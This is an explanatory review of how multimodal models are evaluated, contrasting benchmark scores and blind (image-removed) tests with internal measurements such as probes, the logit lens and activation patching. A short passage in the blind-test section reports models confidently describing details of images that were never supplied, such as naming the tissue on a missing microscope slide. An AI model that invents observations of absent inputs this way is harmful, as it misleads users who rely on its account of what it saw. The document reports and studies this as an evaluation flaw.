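# Benchmark scores and internal representations in multimodal models: what external tests miss

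## What do a benchmark score and an internal measurement each tell us?

A multimodal model is a neural network that takes in more than one kind of input, or modality, such as text, images, audio or video, and usually answers in text. Chat assistants that read screenshots, charts and photographs run on such models. Developers compare the models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report the share of questions each model gets right. This is black-box evaluation, meaning that the evaluator judges a model only by its outputs for given inputs. A separate line of research, interpretability, examines the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. Researchers rarely combine the two approaches. In *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) criticized most evaluations of multimodal models for measuring only external performance and rarely analyzing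 how the models internally encode where a piece of evidence came from or whether it matters.

### One question, from picture to answer

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a hallway with three coats on three hooks. The green coat hangs on the left hook. The user types, "Nora's coat is the green one. Her brother rides a bicycle. Which hook holds Nora's coat: left, middle or right?"

Most current models that answer such questions have an image encoder, a large language model, and a small bridge between them, according to *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025). A typical example is Qwen3-VL, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba whose parameters anyone can download. According to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers), each describing a small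 patch. A two-layer network then compresses every block of 2×2 neighbouring vectors into one vector, called a visual token, of the length that the language model uses for words. The typed text is also split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own vector. The visual and text tokens then form a single sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors in the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL as entering the context "like the embedding of any other token".

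The language model, also called the decoder, is a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, the vector of numbers that the model holds for that token. A layer updates the hidden state by first adding information from other tokens, through a mechanism called attention, and then adding the output of a small network that works on each token separately. *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks* (Yu and Lee, 2025) examines LLaVA-1.5, an older open model with 32 layers, 4,096 numbers in each hidden state and 576 tokens for each image. In that model, the hallway photograph alone would take up about 2.4 million numbers at every layer.

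In the usual design, a token can draw only on the tokens before it. If the photograph comes before the question, the hidden states at the photograph's positions are therefore the same whatever the user asks. Any sign that the green coat is relevant to the question can appear only at later tokens.

The model computes its answer from the final hidden state of the prompt's last token. It multiplies that state by a matrix with one row for each entry in its vocabulary, which gives each entry a score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If "left" has the highest probability, the model outputs "left". For longer answers, it appends each new token and repeats the process.

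Some models depart from this plan, which affects what a measurement at a given layer means. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three levels of its encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the first three decoder layers, so image information enters the decoder at several points. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 has no image encoder. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single matrix of 35 million parameters that projects raw patches of 48×48 pixels into the decoder, replacing the 550-million-parameter encoder used in the larger versions. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that the early decoder layers do the encoder's work in models without one. Decoder layer 3 in one model may therefore correspond to a stage that another model finishes before its decoder begins.

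### What a score averages away

Benchmark accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. For $N$ questions with correct answers $y_i$ and model answers $\hat{y}_i$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. On multiple-choice questions with four options, blind guessing gives about 25%.

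A hypothetical benchmark has 100 questions with short written answers, so lucky guesses don't affect the score. Seventy questions need one fact. The other thirty, like the question about Nora's coat, require the model to combine a fact from the text with a fact from the picture.

| | Correct on 70 single-fact questions | Correct on 30 combination questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 0 | 70% |
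| Model B | 49 | 21 | 70% |

Model A answers every single-fact question correctly but fails whenever it has to combine facts, while Model B gets 70% of each type right. Both score 70% overall only because of the mix of questions. With equal numbers of each type, Model A would drop to 50% and Model B would stay at 70%. With ninety single-fact questions and ten combinations, Model A would lead by 90% to 70%. A score is a weighted average of the accuracies on each type of question, and the benchmark's designer sets the weights, often without meaning to.

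Real benchmarks have this problem to varying degrees. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) ran 36 language models on 19 text benchmarks, grouped the questions by how similarly each model behaved on them, and measured how evenly performance spread over the groups. They then thinned out the over-represented groups and scored the models again. Scores changed fairly little on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, but substantially on PubMedQA, which covers medical research. *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (2025) found something similar in benchmarks with images. On questions built from two image collections, a model given only the text scored barely above chance overall, but the average hid a subset, about the relative location of objects, that the model could often answer correctly.

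The underlying issue is construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Evaluators can check this with a blind test, asking the same questions with the image, audio or video removed. They can also break the score down by question type, which anyone publishing a benchmark should do.

Even a breakdown showing that Model A fails every combination question leaves the cause open. Those questions may use busier photographs, in which the encoder never separated the green coat from its neighbours. The coat's position may have reached the decoder but not the last token, where the answer forms. Both facts may have reached that token without the model joining them, or the sentence about the bicycle may have crowded one of them out. Each of these faults can produce the same wrong word. A representation failure is an error that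 a model makes because it never encoded the needed evidence, while a utilization failure is an error that it makes despite having encoded that evidence. A developer would repair the first with a better encoder and the second perhaps by training the decoder differently.

More specific questions can narrow the list of possible faults. An evaluator could ask Model A to name the colour of the coat on each hook, and a correct reply would make a fault in the encoder less likely. But asking a new question means running the model again, which produces different hidden states after the photograph. What the model can report when asked directly may therefore differ from what it had available at the last token of the original prompt.

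### Where a fact came from, and whether it matters

Two properties of evidence recur in research on these failures. Modality identity is internal information about which modality a piece of input came from. Evidence relevance is whether a piece of input is needed for the answer or is a distractor. In the hallway example, the model needs both the text fact "Nora's coat is green" and the image fact "The green coat hangs on the left hook." The text fact about the brother's bicycle is a distractor.

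A fact's source and its relevance can vary independently. The sentence about the bicycle has the same source as a fact that matters, so a model that encoded source perfectly and nothing else could not tell which sentence to ignore. Wang and colleagues designed their experiments to vary the two properties separately. They rendered simple facts as written sentences, synthetic speech or diagrams, controlled which modality carried the decisive fact, and added irrelevant facts.

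### The tools for looking inside

A researcher who has the model's parameters can run it on the hallway prompt and save the hidden state of any token at any layer. Hidden states are lists of numbers that people can't interpret directly, so the other tools are used to extract information from them.

Attention weights are the easiest to read. From the hidden state of token $i$ the model computes a query vector $q_i$, and from each earlier token $j$ (and $i$ itself) a key vector $k_j$. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

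$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The weights add up to 1, and token $i$ receives a correspondingly weighted sum of further vectors, called values, from the other tokens. So attention answers the question of where a token drew its information from at one step. Chen and colleagues used it to follow a model without an image encoder through training. Before a sudden fall in the model's error, attention to visual tokens at layer 12 stood at 0.217; afterwards it was 0.645.

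A large attention weight doesn't prove that the picture mattered, because a token can have a large weight and a value vector that adds almost nothing. Low weights can also mislead. By the middle layers, some of the text tokens may already hold information from the picture, and the last token can get it from them. Lin and colleagues report that attention helps to diagnose errors and suggest hypotheses, but that earlier research warns against equating it with an explanation.

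A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from the model's hidden states or attention. The standard version is logistic regression. For a hidden state $h$,

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where $W$ is a matrix of weights, $b$ a vector of constants and $p$ the probability of each possible value of the property. To find out whether the last token carries the position of the green coat, one would collect a few thousand hallway photographs, label each with the correct hook, run the unchanged model on all of them, and save the last token's hidden state at, say, layer 20. One would then fit $W$ and $b$ on most of the examples and test the probe on the rest. The classifier can be tiny next to the model. In *Cosine Misleads* (2026) it maps a hidden state of 2,048 numbers to four answer letters, which takes 8,192 weights and four constants.

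Researchers choose which layers and tokens to probe. *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026) trains separate probes at each layer for the image tokens, the text tokens, all tokens together and the last token, then compares their accuracy with that of the model's own responses. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) probes both the image encoder and the language model for the coordinates of points in a chart, to separate failures to encode the chart from failures to extract the encoded information. Some test images had combinations of coordinates that never occurred in training, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by memorizing whole positions. A probe that takes attention weights as input, as in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, tests only the pattern of attention. If it performs poorly, the hidden states could still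 contain the property.

An internal measurement can depend on how a question is worded. Yu and Lee trained a probe at each of LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers to identify a dog's breed while the model answered whether the image showed an animal. The correct answer was always yes. Replacing "show" with "feature" in the question cut the probe's accuracy at layer 13 by about 40%, although the picture and the answer stayed the same.

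Researchers often report a probe's performance as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. If a probe for relevance scores three needed facts at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two distractors at 0.5 and 0.2, the needed fact scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC is useful when one class is rare. If nine facts in ten are distractors, a classifier that labels everything a distractor has 90% accuracy but an AUC of 0.5.

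The logit lens needs no labels and no training. It takes a hidden state from an intermediate layer and applies the model's own final step to it, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

$$p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(l)})).$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the hidden state at layer $l$, $\mathrm{norm}$ is the model's usual rescaling before output, and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the logits. Applying the lens at every layer to the last token of the hallway prompt might show "middle" scoring highest at layer 15 and "left" scoring highest at layer 22. A variant, the tuned lens, first passes the state through a small learned transformation, because early layers do not always store information in the format that the final step uses. Both versions detect information only to the extent that it favours some words over others. A state could hold the coat's position without yet raising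 the score of "left", so a probe might find information that the lens misses.

These methods all observe the model without intervening, whereas activation patching replaces hidden states in one run with those from another to see whether the answer changes. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves its internal values, runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting selected values with the saved ones, and checks how far the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this across layers and components shows where in the model the difference between the landmarks affects the answer.

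In the hallway example, the second run could use a photograph with the green coat on the right hook. A common measure is the logit of "left" minus the logit of "right". This difference might be 4 with the original photograph and −4 with the altered one. If it rises to 2 when the altered run receives the original's hidden states at layer 20, the patch has restored 6 of the 8 points, or 75% of the effect.

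The direction of copying also matters. Copying states from a correct run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted states into a correct run tests whether the states they replace were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these tests are not symmetric, and their results differ on questions that combine facts. If the corrupted prompt changes both Nora's coat colour and the photograph, restoring only the photograph's contribution may not restore the answer, since the colour is still wrong. But corrupting either one in a correct run would break the answer.

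### Present, decodable, used

With these tools a researcher can make three different claims about the green coat's position, and papers slide between them easily.

The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that the hidden states differ in some systematic way according to which hook holds the coat. A stronger claim is that the information is decodable, meaning that a particular probe can read it. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that training a probe amounts to estimating how much information a representation shares with a property, but the estimate depends on the kind of probe. In a simplified hallway with two coats and two hooks, the text makes Nora's coat green or red, and the photograph has the green coat on the left or on the right. A hidden state that stored these two facts along separate directions would fully determine the answer, but no linear probe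 could read "left" or "right" from it, because the answer is an exclusive or of the two facts and neither fact alone favours either answer. A failed linear probe therefore does not prove that the information is absent. A successful probe can also mislead, because a flexible enough probe can memorise its training labels.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the information, meaning that its answer depends on it. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) show that information can be decodable from a model's hidden states yet leave little trace in the scores that determine its answer. They gave three models computer-drawn scenes of simple objects and asked whether a certain object, such as a blue sphere, was in the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, probes on the best layer's hidden states estimated the number of other objects in the scene with an average error of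 0.6, though none of the questions were about those objects. Probes that received only the two top logits, those for "yes" and "no", had an average error of 1.78, not much better than the baseline of 2.

Even this does not quite prove that the model ignored the property. A model may rely on a property and then output a word that does not reveal it, just as "yes" does not reveal which features of the sphere the model checked. Only an intervention can test dependence directly. This is the central argument of *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026). Probes give evidence of association and patching gives evidence about the effects of an intervention, so a successful probe does not justify claims about those effects. The paper cites cases where a probe reads a property accurately but pushing the hidden states along the same direction does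 not reliably change behaviour. A successful patch establishes an effect only for the prompts and the replacement that the researcher tried, and it does not show that the patched layer is the only route to the answer.

A benchmark needs only a model's answers, but probing and patching hidden states require access to its internals. *CueClash* (2026), a test of how models judge depth in pictures, used the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL for probing because the strongest models it tested are closed. The hidden states of these Qwen models held far more of the depth information than the maps the models drew. Some commercial services expose the top 20 logits for each output token. In a simulation of such access, Fedzechkina and colleagues found that probes could still identify, at better than chance, many properties nobody had asked about.

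## Do high scores show that models use what they see and hear?

Anyone who can send questions to a model can run a blind test, which asks a benchmark's questions without the images, audio or video. The test works even if the company behind the model releases only its answers. If the model scores almost as well as it does with the full material, it can get much of the information it was meant to see or hear from the wording of the questions or from memory.

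### Language shortcuts in visual question answering

Researchers have tested models without the image since the first large benchmarks of questions about photographs. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, trace the practice to VQA, whose creators reported how well a model did when given only the question. On Visual7W, a multiple-choice benchmark, models given only the question and the candidate answers were competitive with models that also received the image.

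Goyal and colleagues revised VQA in 2017, in a paper titled *Making the V in VQA Matter*. Shortcuts survived the revision. The DatologyAI Team (2026), in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, removed the images from the revised version, VQA-v2, and found that models could still answer over 70% of the questions. (DatologyAI is a data-curation company, so it has an interest in finding flawed data.)

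Brown and colleagues distinguish knowledge-based shortcuts from statistical ones. A knowledge-based shortcut uses general knowledge, so a model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" from what it knows about appliances. A statistical shortcut is possible when some answers are correct much more often than others. In VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding of videos, the correct answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". CV-Bench asks which of two objects in a photograph is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 questions that mention one.

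Some benchmark designers now filter out questions that models can answer without the image. For MMStar, they discarded candidate questions that language models answered from the text alone, then reviewed the rest by hand. The first step in building MMMU-Pro was to take MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, and remove the questions that text-only models got right. Both filters can become less effective over time, because newer models know more and may have seen the published questions during training.

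### Blind accuracy on recent benchmarks

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave blind tests to four models that now have successors: OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro versions of Google's Gemini. They used three general benchmarks (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three medical ones (VQA-RAD for radiology, MicroVQA for microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM for expert-level medical questions). In the blind condition they left the prompts unchanged, including phrases such as "based on the provided image", and simply did not attach an image. For each model and benchmark they then calculated a mirage score:

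$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%.$$

On average, models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks near the top.

The mirage score is not corrected for guessing, which matters a lot for some of these benchmarks. The version of VQA-RAD that Asadi and colleagues used consists of 430 yes/no questions. If a model scored 70% on it with images and guessed at random without them, its mirage score would be about 71%.

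Asadi and colleagues also report that accuracy without images was larger than the improvement from images for every pairing of model and benchmark, but question counts elsewhere in their paper show at least two exceptions. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions correctly without images, or 32.1%, and 68.8% with them. The images added 36.7 points, more than the score without them. The same was true on MedXpertQA-MM, where the model scored 37.9% without images and 77.8% with them. Of the three models in that comparison, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest with images and lowest without them.

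A model can also get a low blind score because it declines to answer. When Brown and colleagues tested GPT-4o blind, they counted replies without a usable answer, mostly refusals, as wrong. A model that points out that the image is missing behaves better than one that answers anyway, but it gets a lower blind score.

Most of the models in *Mirage* seldom pointed out that an image was missing. On 200 open questions about absent images, they described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide that was missing, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each described textbook features. A detailed visual description in a model's reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the model used an image.

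Some of the blind accuracy probably comes from familiarity with the benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro did better on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the dataset, as one would expect if its training data included these public questions or similar ones.

Instructions also affect accuracy. Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to take its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2. The researchers suggest that when the model treats an image as present, it works in a different mode and exploits patterns that it does not use when it knowingly guesses. They tested only one model and did not examine its internal states. Being asked to guess might simply make a model reason less before it answers. Either way, designers who look for flawed questions by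 asking models to guess will miss some that models can answer without the image.

Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used a broader sample in *MMGist*, with 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. Five smaller models from different companies answered each question eight times without the image. They were right 51.2% of the time on MMMU and 66.7% of the time on AI2D, which has questions about school science diagrams. AI2D's rate was the highest of the 18. Yuan and colleagues removed yes/no questions that the models answered correctly without the image more than 80% of the time, and other questions that they answered correctly more than 50% of the time. That eliminated 9,465 questions, or 40.7% of the pool.

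### What a model can learn from the questions alone

An ordinary blind test measures what a model can answer from prior knowledge, but a model can also learn patterns specific to a benchmark. Asadi and colleagues demonstrated this with ReXVQA, which has about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions without the images. On a held-out test set, still without images, it beat all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

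This result is mainly about ReXVQA. The small model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, which gave it a large advantage over the radiologists. The result proves that the wording and answer patterns are enough for a winning score, but not that the larger models got their scores that way.

Most multimodal benchmarks come with no training questions. Brown and colleagues therefore advise designers to "train on the test set" before releasing it. The designer splits the questions into five parts, trains a text-only model on four of them with the correct answers, and tests it on the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every question a score from a model that never trained on it. A high score means the model can probably answer the question without the image, and the designer can then rewrite the question, remove it or accept the flaw. On one modern graphics processor, the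 procedure took about 36 minutes for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions.

The table shows results for Qwen2-7B, a text-only model with 7 billion parameters. Scores are the average probability that the model gave to the correct option or, for numerical questions, a measure of how close its answer was to the correct one.

| Benchmark | Blind score before training | Blind score after training | Change in points |
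|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Qwen2-7B, a text-only model, scores near chance without training on both the multiple-choice half of VSI-Bench (25.5) and MMStar (24.2). Training on the benchmarks' questions adds 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar, so the two look equally sound only before training. Training on MMMU's questions hardly helps, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without images, so success without images on MMMU comes mostly from knowledge models already have.

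Models can learn statistical shortcuts without access to the test set. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model, on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score with video rose by 20.4 points, from 36.7 to 57.1. Its score without video rose by almost as much, 18.8 points, from 25.9 to 44.7, so the gain with video is weak evidence of better spatial understanding.

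Hand-written filters then removed the 54% of VSI-Bench questions with the most predictable answers. The trained model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with video fell less, from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the wider gap came from which questions were removed.

### Removing the questions that models answer blind

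Asadi and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, B-Clean. An evaluator first tests every model under comparison without images, removes each question that at least one of them got right, and then scores all the models with images on the remaining questions. The researchers tried B-Clean with three models on three benchmarks. The percentages below are accuracies with images, before and after cleaning.

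| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

B-Clean removed about three quarters of each benchmark, but lucky guesses account for a good part of that. MedXpertQA-MM questions have five options. If every question required the image and three models guessed independently without it, at least one model would answer correctly on $1-(4/5)^3$, or 49%, of the questions, and B-Clean would discard them.

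The cleaning also biases the benchmark, because it keeps only the questions that every model got wrong without the image, including many where the text points to a wrong option. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's 15.4% is below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. A model that combines text and image sensibly will do worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures or comparing them with the scores of models that weren't included in the cleaning.

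The MMMU-Pro row also gives evidence that the models use images. None of the three models could answer any of those 428 questions without images, but with images they got 67–73% of them right. A model that ignored images and always gave the same reply to the same text would score zero on these questions. The models therefore clearly use images on most of the 428, though this doesn't show whether they do so on the other 1,302.

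Cleaning changed the order of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two benchmarks, but it may matter less when more models are compared. Yuan and colleagues also removed questions that nearly all models found easy and questions with faulty answers, which left 7,262 of the original 23,250. Scores fell by 20.3% on average, but the ranking of 27 models was almost the same as on the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Blind-solvable questions seem to inflate all models' scores and to affect the order mainly between models with similar scores, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were only 0.4 points apart on the uncleaned MedXpertQA-MM.

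### Benchmarks that models cannot solve blind

High blind scores are avoidable. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote 522 tasks that require inferring something an image or video implies but doesn't show, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Models answer in their own words, and another model grades each answer against a list of required points. People scored 93.1%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them, which would be a mirage score of about 12%.

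The 6.6% blind score is mostly luck. GPT-6 Astra got only 4 of the 522 tasks right on all three blind attempts, and its correct answers were concentrated on questions with two possible answers. It scored higher blind on the video tasks (11.7%) than on the image tasks (2.4%). Guo and colleagues ran this control only on their strongest model, but weaker models would have little room to do better blind, since several scored just over 20% even with the images.

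The lack of answer options probably explains much of the difference from the benchmarks in *Mirage*. The DatologyAI Team turned AI2D's multiple-choice questions into open ones and kept the diagrams. Average accuracy fell from 77.56% to 40.53%, so the options had been helping models even when they had the diagrams. Using new questions also contributes to the difference, since no model can have memorised them.

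*MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 5,620 real online consultations from a Chinese internet hospital, in which patients had uploaded photographs, laboratory reports or scans. The model writes the doctor's next message. A grader adds points for each desirable element, subtracts points for errors such as unsafe advice, and divides the total by the maximum. Frontier models scored between 23.2 and 35.1 without the images, and 14 to 20 points higher with them. The few specialised medical models that accept images gained less than 6 points.

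Selection partly explains these gains, because Zhou and colleagues kept only consultations in which a language model had judged the images necessary for a good reply. This is a reasonable way to test image use, but the gains of 14 to 20 points do not show how often images matter in ordinary consultations. The medical models' small gain is more informative because they were tested on the same cases.

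### What a high blind score leaves open

A mirage score is a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them, so a score of 75% does not mean that the model ignores the image three quarters of the time. In an invented example, a benchmark has 100 questions with four options each, so guessing gives 25%. A model that scores 80% with the images and 60% without them has a mirage score of 75%, but some of its 60 correct answers without the images could be lucky guesses.

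The first correction is for luck. If a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)\times 0.25$, so

$$k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

The model therefore knows about 47 answers without the images and about 73 with them. Adjusted for guessing, the ratio is 64%.

That still does not show how the model answers when the image is there. Suppose the images contain the answers to all 73 questions and the text also gives away 47 of them. One model might answer those 47 from the text and use the image only for the other 26. Another might read all 73 answers from the images and use the text only when an image is missing. Both would score 80% with images and 60% without.

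The difference between the two scores means that at least 20 answers changed from wrong to right when the images were added. The true number could be higher because images can also mislead the model. For example, 30 answers might have changed from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. Counting both kinds of change requires the model's answers to individual questions, not just the published averages.

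Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, sort questions by which evidence is enough to answer them: the text, the image, either one alone, or only the two together. To determine the categories, they had people attempt 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks under controlled conditions. Their automatic method estimates the same categories by combining an analysis of each question's content with the answers of a pool of models that receive the text, the image, both or neither. If either source is enough, a correct answer without the image doesn't indicate a flaw in the model. However, the categories describe the questions and don't show which source a model relied on when it had both. To learn that, an evaluator has to test the model with text and images that conflict.

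### Changing the part of the image that matters

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) removed visual input from seven open models. Their main benchmark was POPE, which asks whether a given object appears in a photograph. All seven models fell to near chance without the image, so POPE passes the ordinary blind test. But deleting a random 75% of the visual tokens lowered the accuracy of two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B, by only about 3%. The image encoder mixes information between patches before the tokens are deleted, so the remaining tokens may have kept some information from the deleted ones.

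The researchers therefore edited the photographs. They took questions whose correct answer was "yes", used automatic tools to locate the object, and altered it in three ways. They blacked out only the object's pixels, blacked out the whole rectangle around it, or had an image generator replace it with something unrelated. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for the six models tested on all three alterations.

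| Model | Original photograph | Object blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

Lan and colleagues treat every remaining "yes" answer as a sign of weak grounding, meaning that the answer does not depend enough on the object itself. This seems too harsh for the blacked-out photographs. A black patch shaped exactly like a baseball glove, on a player's hand, is fairly good evidence of a baseball glove. Even when a black rectangle hides the object, a model that infers what is behind it from the rest of the scene is still using the image.

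Replacing the object is a better test than covering it with a black rectangle, because the photograph then shows something else in its place. Qwen3-VL-8B answered yes for 84% of the photographs with a black rectangle but only 34% of those with a replacement, so it did respond to what was in that spot. Still, 34% is a high error rate. Some of these errors may be due to imperfect edits or to a second object of the same kind elsewhere in the picture, but such flaws affect all the models alike, so they cannot explain why LLaVA-1.5-7B said yes almost twice as often.

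Editing an image can also weaken a model's preference for an answer without changing the answer. Lan and colleagues measured this with the margin $\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives each word. The margin shrank after every alteration, but the answer often remained yes. Calculating the margin requires only these two probabilities and no hidden states, so researchers can measure it through commercial services that expose output probabilities.

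Tests that replace an object in an image can show that an answer depends on that region of the image, which a blind test cannot do. But when the answer stays the same after the replacement, these tests do not show why. The encoder may not have represented the new object, or the decoder may have received that information but relied on the surrounding scene instead.

### The same content in different modalities

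Another way to test a model from outside is to keep the problem the same and change only its form. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) does this in four fields where experts use both a written notation and a picture. A chess position can be a line of letters and digits or a drawing of the board, and a molecule can be a string of symbols or a structural diagram. Music can be in a text notation or on a staff, and a network can be a table of connections or a drawing of dots and lines. Each model answered all 3,200 four-option questions three times, once with the notation, once with the picture and once with both.

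Most of the 21 models did better with notation than with pictures. GPT-5 scored 80.4% with notation, 63.2% with pictures and 85.7% with both. The gap varied widely between fields. In chess, GPT-5 did slightly better with the picture (74.6%) than with notation (71.0%), but in music it scored 80.6% with text notation and 34.3% with the staff, where guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 97.4% on networks shown as tables and 39.4% on networks shown as drawings.

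Tang and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the same answer to both versions of a question. For GPT-5 the figure was 62.7%. Some agreement is inevitable between two fairly accurate sets of answers. If the two sets were otherwise unrelated, with accuracies $p_L$ for notation and $p_V$ for pictures, and wrong answers spread evenly over the three wrong options, the expected agreement would be

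$$p_L\,p_V + \frac{(1-p_L)(1-p_V)}{3}.$$

With GPT-5's accuracies, this gives 53.2% agreement. The highest agreement those accuracies allow is 82.8%. To reach it, the model would have to correctly answer in notation every question it answers correctly as a picture, and give the same wrong answer whenever it gets both forms wrong. The actual agreement is 62.7%, much closer to 53.2% than to 82.8%. Even the agreement above 53.2% need not mean that the model processes the two forms alike, because questions that are easy in one form may also be easy in the other.

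SEAM can show that the form of a problem lowers a model's accuracy, and in which field, but it is less good at explaining why. Tang and colleagues suspected that models split chess notation into unhelpful tokens, for example by treating two adjacent pawns, "PP", as one unit. When they forced Qwen2.5-VL-72B to use separate tokens, its accuracy went from 54.2% to 54.0%. They suggest that the benefit of better tokens was roughly offset by the harm from unfamiliar ones. The two scores are equally compatible with that explanation and with the change in tokens having no effect.

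*XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to sound. Each question has a context, such as a dog barking, and four options. The context can be text, an image or video, or audio, and the options come in one of the other two modalities, which gives six arrangements of each of the 10,138 questions. The whole context is always in one modality, whereas *Compose and Fuse* distributes the separate facts of a problem among modalities in six ways. The table shows the accuracy of people and of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the comparison.

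| Context | Options | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image or video | Text | 88.6% | 95.6% |
| Text | Image or video | 79.8% | 91.8% |
| Audio | Text | 71.0% | 92.4% |
| Text | Audio | 64.4% | 91.1% |
| Image or video | Audio | 60.8% | 86.4% |
| Audio | Image or video | 58.9% | 91.5% |

The human results are an important control because a recording of an instrument might be harder to recognise than a photograph of it, which would explain a model's lower score on audio. With text options, people lost only 3.2 points when the context changed from vision to audio, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 17.6.

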